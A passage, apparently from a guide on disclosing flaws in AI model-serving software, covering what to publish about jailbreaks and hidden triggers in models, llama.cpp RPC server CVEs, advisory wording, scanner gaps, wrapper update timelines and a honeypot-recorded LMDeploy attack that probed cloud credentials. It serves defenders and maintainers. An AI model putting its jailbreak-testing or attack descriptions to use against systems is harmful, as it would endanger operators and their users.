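| A new jailbreak works on several developers' models | The affected models, success rates, test settings and defences, but no working prompts, attack tools or harmful answers |
| The jailbreak is already widely known | The same, with a reference to the earlier description |
| A hidden trigger harms users | The trigger itself, after hubs and large hosts have had time to search for it and block it |
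| Ordinary questions get dangerous or insecure answers | Full examples, once the developer has had a chance to reply |

Full examples are safe to publish when ordinary questions cause the flawed behavior, because they mainly help users avoid it. Whether to publish a trigger phrase is less clear, because attackers could use it, but operators need to know the phrase to search for it.

The main drawback of withholding prompts is that outsiders can't check the claim, as with Cisco's private database. The finder can partly address this by giving the full set to the developers, to companies that make filters, and to researchers who agree to keep it private. Publishing a harmless demonstration also helps. For example, the finder could tell the model to protect an invented password, then report how often the method gets it to reveal the password. An operator can then ask the finder for the test privately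 and run it on their own server without producing anything dangerous.

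## Publishing the fix so that it reaches running servers

Operators can't install a fixed inference engine until they learn that it exists and that they need it. Many run the engine inside another product, so that product's developers need to know too. Attackers will also read any advisory that reaches these two groups.

### What to put in the advisory

On 26 November 2026 VulnCheck published CVE-2026-137567, a critical flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, the optional program that spreads a model's work over several machines. The server skipped a check when a request involved an empty block of data, and could then write to memory it should not have changed. The server requires no password, so anyone who could reach it could crash it or run code on the machine. According to *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026), Min P. Hong of SEWORKS found the flaw, and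 llama.cpp had released a fixed build two days before the announcement.

A good advisory for this flaw could contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Builds b11450 to b12657, with the matching numbered versions and Linux packages |
| Affected set-ups | Only machines that run the RPC server |
| Default | Off, since an operator has to start the RPC server separately |
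| Fix | Build b12658 of 24 November, and the first numbered version that includes it |
| Mitigation | Stop the RPC server, or let only trusted machines reach its port, 50052 |
| Related projects | Products that include the RPC server, and whether each has updated |
| Machine-readable record | The same version range, and the code change that fixed the flaw |

The official description, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), is much less detailed. It lists the affected builds and the component, but no mitigation or related products. It also includes the commands an attacker would send, which few operators need to know.

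The severity score doesn't make up for this. Faisal gives 9.8 out of 10 and ThreatRoundup gives 9.3, apparently because they use different versions of the scoring system. Someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server is not affected, even though both scores suggest an emergency.

Version ranges need exact wording. Faisal also describes CVE-2026-137057, which lets outsiders hang llama.cpp's main server. He writes that it affects builds b7118 to b12604 and that b12604 fixed it, so an operator running b12604 can't tell whether to update. Writing "before b12604" would have avoided the ambiguity.

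Other notices include helpful details that an operator can check in a few minutes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, about llama.cpp's option to unload an idle model, names the setting that has to be on and explains that an attacker must hit a narrow window while the server goes to sleep. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that attackers can exhaust a vLLM server's memory through one model family, Nemotron-VL, on versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.

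Notices can also go out of date, as CERT/CC's April note on SGLang did. In July 2026, Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869* still said there was no fix for a llama.cpp flaw that let a negative number in a request corrupt the server's memory. Build b8908 had apparently fixed it by June, according to tokenfeed's *llamacpp patches a flaw that let clients corrupt its memory*. Anyone who relied on Averlon's notice could have kept running a vulnerable server, thinking there was no fix to install.

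Notices about the October flaw in LMCache disagree in the same way. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) states no fix exists. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, gives 0.5.6 as the first unaffected version. One notice may be newer, or OffSeq may have named a version that users could not yet install. Advisories should therefore give the fixed version's release date as well as its number.

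### What scanners miss

A vulnerability scanner lists the software on a machine and compares names and versions with public records of known flaws. If a flaw has no record, as with the six parser flaws posted in May, most scanners can't detect it.

Even a published record may be of little use to a scanner. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes another flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server. Like the record for SGLang's template flaw, it gives a commit, "bec4772f6", instead of a release number. The National Vulnerability Database has also marked the entry "Deferred", meaning that its staff don't plan to add the usual details, such as a standard product name. A scanner that relies on those details may never report the flaw.

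llama.cpp makes matching harder because it has several numbering systems. Its build numbers rise with almost every change, and it also has numbered versions, such as the one announced in ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) on 13 November. Linux distributions add their own labels. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* lists packages called 1:0.2.0+dfsg1-1 and 1:0.4.0+dfsg-1, both vulnerable to yet another RPC flaw. Debian's staff had matched that flaw to their packages by hand. Without such work, an operator with version 0.4.0 can't easily tell what "before b12658" means for them.

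Copied code is the hardest case. A llama.cpp vulnerability is listed under llama.cpp, but a scanner may detect only the desktop application that has llama.cpp compiled into it. A vLLM record would not have matched SGLang's copy of vLLM's faulty messaging code either, because SGLang doesn't install the vLLM package to get that code.

Better records solve part of this. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), a structured data record about an error in llama.cpp's model file reader, links the flaw's different identifiers and names the code change that fixed it. A tool can look for that change in a project's history. This works for a modified copy of llama.cpp that has kept its history, but not for a project whose developer pasted in a few files. For those projects, the finder still has to search for the faulty code itself.

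Scanners can also raise false alarms. A scanner that checks only the build number will flag CVE-2026-137567 on machines that never run the RPC server. A product's makers can prevent some false alarms by publishing a machine-readable statement, known as VEX, of whether the flaw affects the product and why.

### From the fixed build to the wrappers

The RPC server flaw became public less than two weeks before 5 December, and several products that include llama.cpp released new versions in that time.

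| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | llama.cpp releases build b12658, with the fix |
| 26 November | VulnCheck publishes the flaw; a report appears on llama.cpp 1.1.0 |
| 29 November | LocalAI 5.1.0 |
| 4 December | Report on llama.cpp 1.1.1 |
| 5 December | Reports on koboldcpp 1.126 and llamafile 0.10.7 |

It is hard to tell which later releases contain the fix. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026) summarises version 1.1.0 as a set of interface changes and new audio features. That version probably includes the fix, which was made two days earlier, but developers sometimes prepare a release from older code. Version 1.1.1, covered in Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026), very likely includes it.

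Local Model Watch's *koboldcpp v1.126公開* (2026) reports that koboldcpp, a program for running models at home, has merged llama.cpp's latest changes. Local Model Watch's *llamafile v0.10.7公開* (2026) reports the same of llamafile, which also fixed a memory error in its own image handling. Neither summary gives the llama.cpp build number. The updates came nine days after VulnCheck's announcement, so both probably include the fix, but users shouldn't have to infer this from dates.

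LocalAI is the most important of these products for this flaw because its users can spread work over several machines. Local Model Watch's *LocalAI v5.1.0リリース* (2026) lists many new features but no llama.cpp build and no security fix. Updating to v5.1.0 is also harder because operators who link machines directly have to delete their old settings and pair the machines again, and those with a cluster have to update every part of it at the same time. Operators may reasonably put that off, especially if the release notes don't suggest urgency. A small release containing only the new engine would be much easier to install.

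There is no clear date for the fix in Ollama or LM Studio, and they may not need it. A product doesn't have the flaw if it lacks the RPC server or if its engine is older than llama.cpp build b11450, where the flaw begins. llama.cpp's build number rose by 54 between 21 and 24 November, or 18 a day. At that pace, b11450 came out around mid-September. A wrapper with an engine from August would be safe from this flaw but could still have several older ones, and its makers could say so in one sentence.

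Linux packages can take longer. Red Hat opened a ticket about the idle-unload flaw in Fedora's llama.cpp package on 12 August. The ticket, *CVE-2026-43631 llama-cpp* (2026), was still marked "new" in early September, with no fixed version. There may have been nothing to package yet, since Tokarev and Itach had found the flaw unpatched in June. Red Hat notes that it opens such tickets on a "best effort basis" and that each package's maintainer has to check whether the flaw applies. For a small package, the maintainer may be a volunteer with other work waiting.

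### How quickly attackers move

The attack on AI-serving software with the best-documented timing targeted LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory. When a user sent the web address of an image, LMDeploy fetched whatever was there, including pages that only machines inside the operator's network should be able to reach. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes the attack, which the security company recorded on a honeypot, a decoy server set up for that purpose.

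The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to read the server's cloud credentials, looked for databases on the same machine, and tested a function that could disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster. According to Sysdig, there was no public attack code at the time, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory.

Sysdig's headline figure is 12 hours and 31 minutes, counted from the advisory's appearance in GitHub's main database. Other starting points give quite different results:

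| Starting point (April 2026, UTC) | Time until the first recorded attack |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09: advisory on LMDeploy's own page | 3 days 12 hours |
| 20 April, 21:16: entry in the National Vulnerability Database | 30 hours |
| 21 April, 15:04: advisory in GitHub's main database | 12½ hours |

Sysdig chose the last date because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search for. That choice is reasonable for measuring how attackers react to a widely visible notice. But anyone following LMDeploy could have read about the flaw three days earlier, so the danger to operators may have begun before 21 April.

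Sysdig set up the decoy only after publication, so other servers may have been attacked before it could record anything. A single session from one address also doesn't show how many attackers there were or how likely any given server was to be hit, and decoys can't show whether real operators lost anything. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting them, but the log it published is specific enough to be convincing.

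Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory now works as a prompt that a language model can use to write an attack. The LMDeploy advisory named the faulty file and the relevant request field, explained the missing check and included sample code. Sysdig has no direct evidence that the LMDeploy attacker used AI, but the concern is sensible.

However, operators need some of the same details. For those who can't update to version 0.12.3, Sysdig suggests a filter that removes image addresses from requests, but to write it they need to know which field to remove. An advisory should name whatever the mitigation depends on and leave out the sample code and attack steps.

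If attackers had reacted equally fast to CVE-2026-137567, the first attempts would have come by 27 November, before any of the wrapper releases in the timeline. Faisal reports no known attacks as of that day. For the first week or so, wrapper users had to rely on closing the port.

### How many servers are exposed, and how quickly operators update

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou et al., 2025) provides the broadest academic count. It reports an internet scan that found 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of model-serving software. Ollama servers answered more than 35% of the requests sent without a password. These servers were not all vulnerable to a particular flaw, but the count shows how many people would depend on a quick update.

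Security companies' counts of machines running Ollama alone vary. SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 in January 2026, while SecurityWeek's article on the Ollama memory leak gave 300,000. Much of the difference may come from how the machines were counted. SentinelLABS and Censys included every machine they had seen over 293 days, but about 23,000 of them produced most of the activity, and many of the others were online only briefly. A finder who compares two such totals could mistake a change in method for progress.

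Scans also miss servers behind a firewall, which matters especially for the RPC flaw because operators usually run the RPC server on an internal network. Faisal points out that such networks are often wider than the operator realises, so an intruder who controls one office computer may be able to reach the server. A scan of the public internet could therefore find few vulnerable servers even if many organisations are at risk.

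There is little good data on how fast people update inference engines. The closest careful study concerns Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaked a server's memory, much as the Ollama flaw did. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites. Two days after the flaw was announced, 11% of the sites that used encryption were still vulnerable. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable after nearly two months.

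Operators of model servers will probably patch more slowly than operators of popular websites did after Heartbleed. That flaw was front-page news, and popular websites have staff to look after them, whereas somebody may have set up a model server for an experiment and forgotten it. Applications that update themselves could get the fix sooner.

Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether contacting operators directly helps. They emailed the owners of some vulnerable networks and delayed emailing the rest. Before the second group was emailed, operators in the first group had patched 39.5% of their servers, compared with 26.8% in the second. A coordinator or a national response team could send similar messages to operators of an exposed engine, preferably with the mitigation in the first line.

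### Fixes that are public but not released

Most open-source projects have a main branch, the shared copy of the code to which developers add finished changes. Many users install only official releases, which may come weeks after a fix is added to the main branch. Until then, an attacker can read the fix, but most users can't install it.

In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, maintainers had fixed 55 flaws by mid-November but released only 14 of the fixes. Some of the other 41 fixes may have been in private copies, but attackers could already use any on a public branch to find the flaw it fixed.

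llama.cpp largely avoids this for people who install its builds, since new ones come out many times a day. The delay moves to the numbered versions, wrappers and Linux packages. A project that releases monthly should prepare the security fix privately, then merge and release it on the same day. If the fix has to go through public review first, the project should plan a release for as soon as the review ends.

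Readers could also easily take a status of "closed" to mean "fixed". Intruder and Debian both note that the GitHub issue about the flaw they describe closed automatically for inactivity, but Debian still listed both of its packages as vulnerable. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) covers another case, in which a contributor had written a fix for a crash in the RPC server, but nobody had accepted it when the record appeared in August. Advisories should state whether a fix is proposed, merged or released.

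### Fixing a flaw quietly

Maintainers sometimes release a fix without mentioning security and publish the advisory later. The delay is meant to give wrappers and Linux distributions time to pick up the new code before most attackers know what to look for. One unremarkable change is easy to overlook among 18 builds a day. The LMDeploy attacker appears to have needed the advisory, which supports the idea that many attackers don't read every code change.

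But developers of wrappers overlook changes that look routine too. They may stay on an old engine for months because it works, and Linux package maintainers may add only the changes marked as security fixes. An attacker can have a language model examine each new build for signs of a repaired flaw, in which case the secrecy mainly hides the fix from the people who should be updating.

llama.cpp's history includes some long gaps, though nobody necessarily planned them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630 llama.cpp* (2026) concerns an error in restoring saved sessions that ends with build b7653. Judging by NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7657*, that was in about January 2026, but the public record came only on 6 August. Attackers needed permission to write to a particular folder, so the danger was limited.

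The second gap, between the release of a fix and the publication of an advisory, is more troubling. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders take over an RPC server without a password. VulnCheck reserved a CVE number on 7 April but did not publish the record until 21 August. Build b8585 contained the fix, and llama.cpp had passed build b9400 by 1 June, so the fix had been public for at least 81 days when VulnCheck published the record. During that time, operators of older servers had no advisory from which to learn that they needed to update.

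A quiet period of a few days, or a week at most, is defensible if it has a fixed end date and someone privately warns the maintainers of the main wrappers and distributions at the start. The two days between the fix for CVE-2026-137567 and its record would qualify if someone gave that warning, but there is no sign that anyone did. If the wrapper maintainers have already had the fix to test under an embargo, the quiet period serves no purpose, and the advisory should come out with the release.

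### Checking that the disclosure is complete

The finder and maintainers should agree before publication who will check whether the fix is arriving. Most of the checks don't take long, and they can share them with a coordinator. Here is how CVE-2026-137567 stood on 5 December:

| Check | How to do it | State of CVE-2026-137567 |
|---|---|---|
| The fix works | Repeat the original test on the released version, then try close variations | Fixed build available |
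| The record is correct | Compare its versions and advice with the current release | Gives the fixed build, but no mitigation or related products |
| Other products have updated | Ask their developers for the engine's build number, or find it in the finished program | Unconfirmed for LocalAI, koboldcpp and llamafile |
| Fewer exposed servers are vulnerable | Repeat the same scan each week | No starting count in the record |
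| Copies are fixed | Repeat the search for the faulty code | No copies listed in the record |

Close variations of a flaw matter a good deal for the RPC server. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier flaw, fixed in build b8492, in which the server skipped its checks if one field was zero. According to Intruder, that fix only made the server reject the zero and left other fields in the same message unchecked, which led to a separate CVE record in August. Faisal cites an analysis that counts CVE-2026-137567 as the server's third critical flaw in about five weeks. Operators who closed the port after the first flaw were protected from outsiders each time, so the advisory should recommend keeping it closed even after the update.

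In the scan, the finder should count updated servers separately from those that no longer respond. Suppose 1,000 exposed servers run an affected version on the day of publication. Two months later, 400 have updated, 350 no longer respond and 250 are unchanged. The number of exposed vulnerable servers has fallen by 75%, but only 40% of the original 1,000 are known to have the fix. Some of the 350 may still be running the old version behind a firewall.

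Another advisory will probably not get the remaining 250 to update. The finder can then give the list to a coordinator or national response team, which can contact the network owners. The finder can also ask the makers of any product that still ships the old engine when they will release an update.
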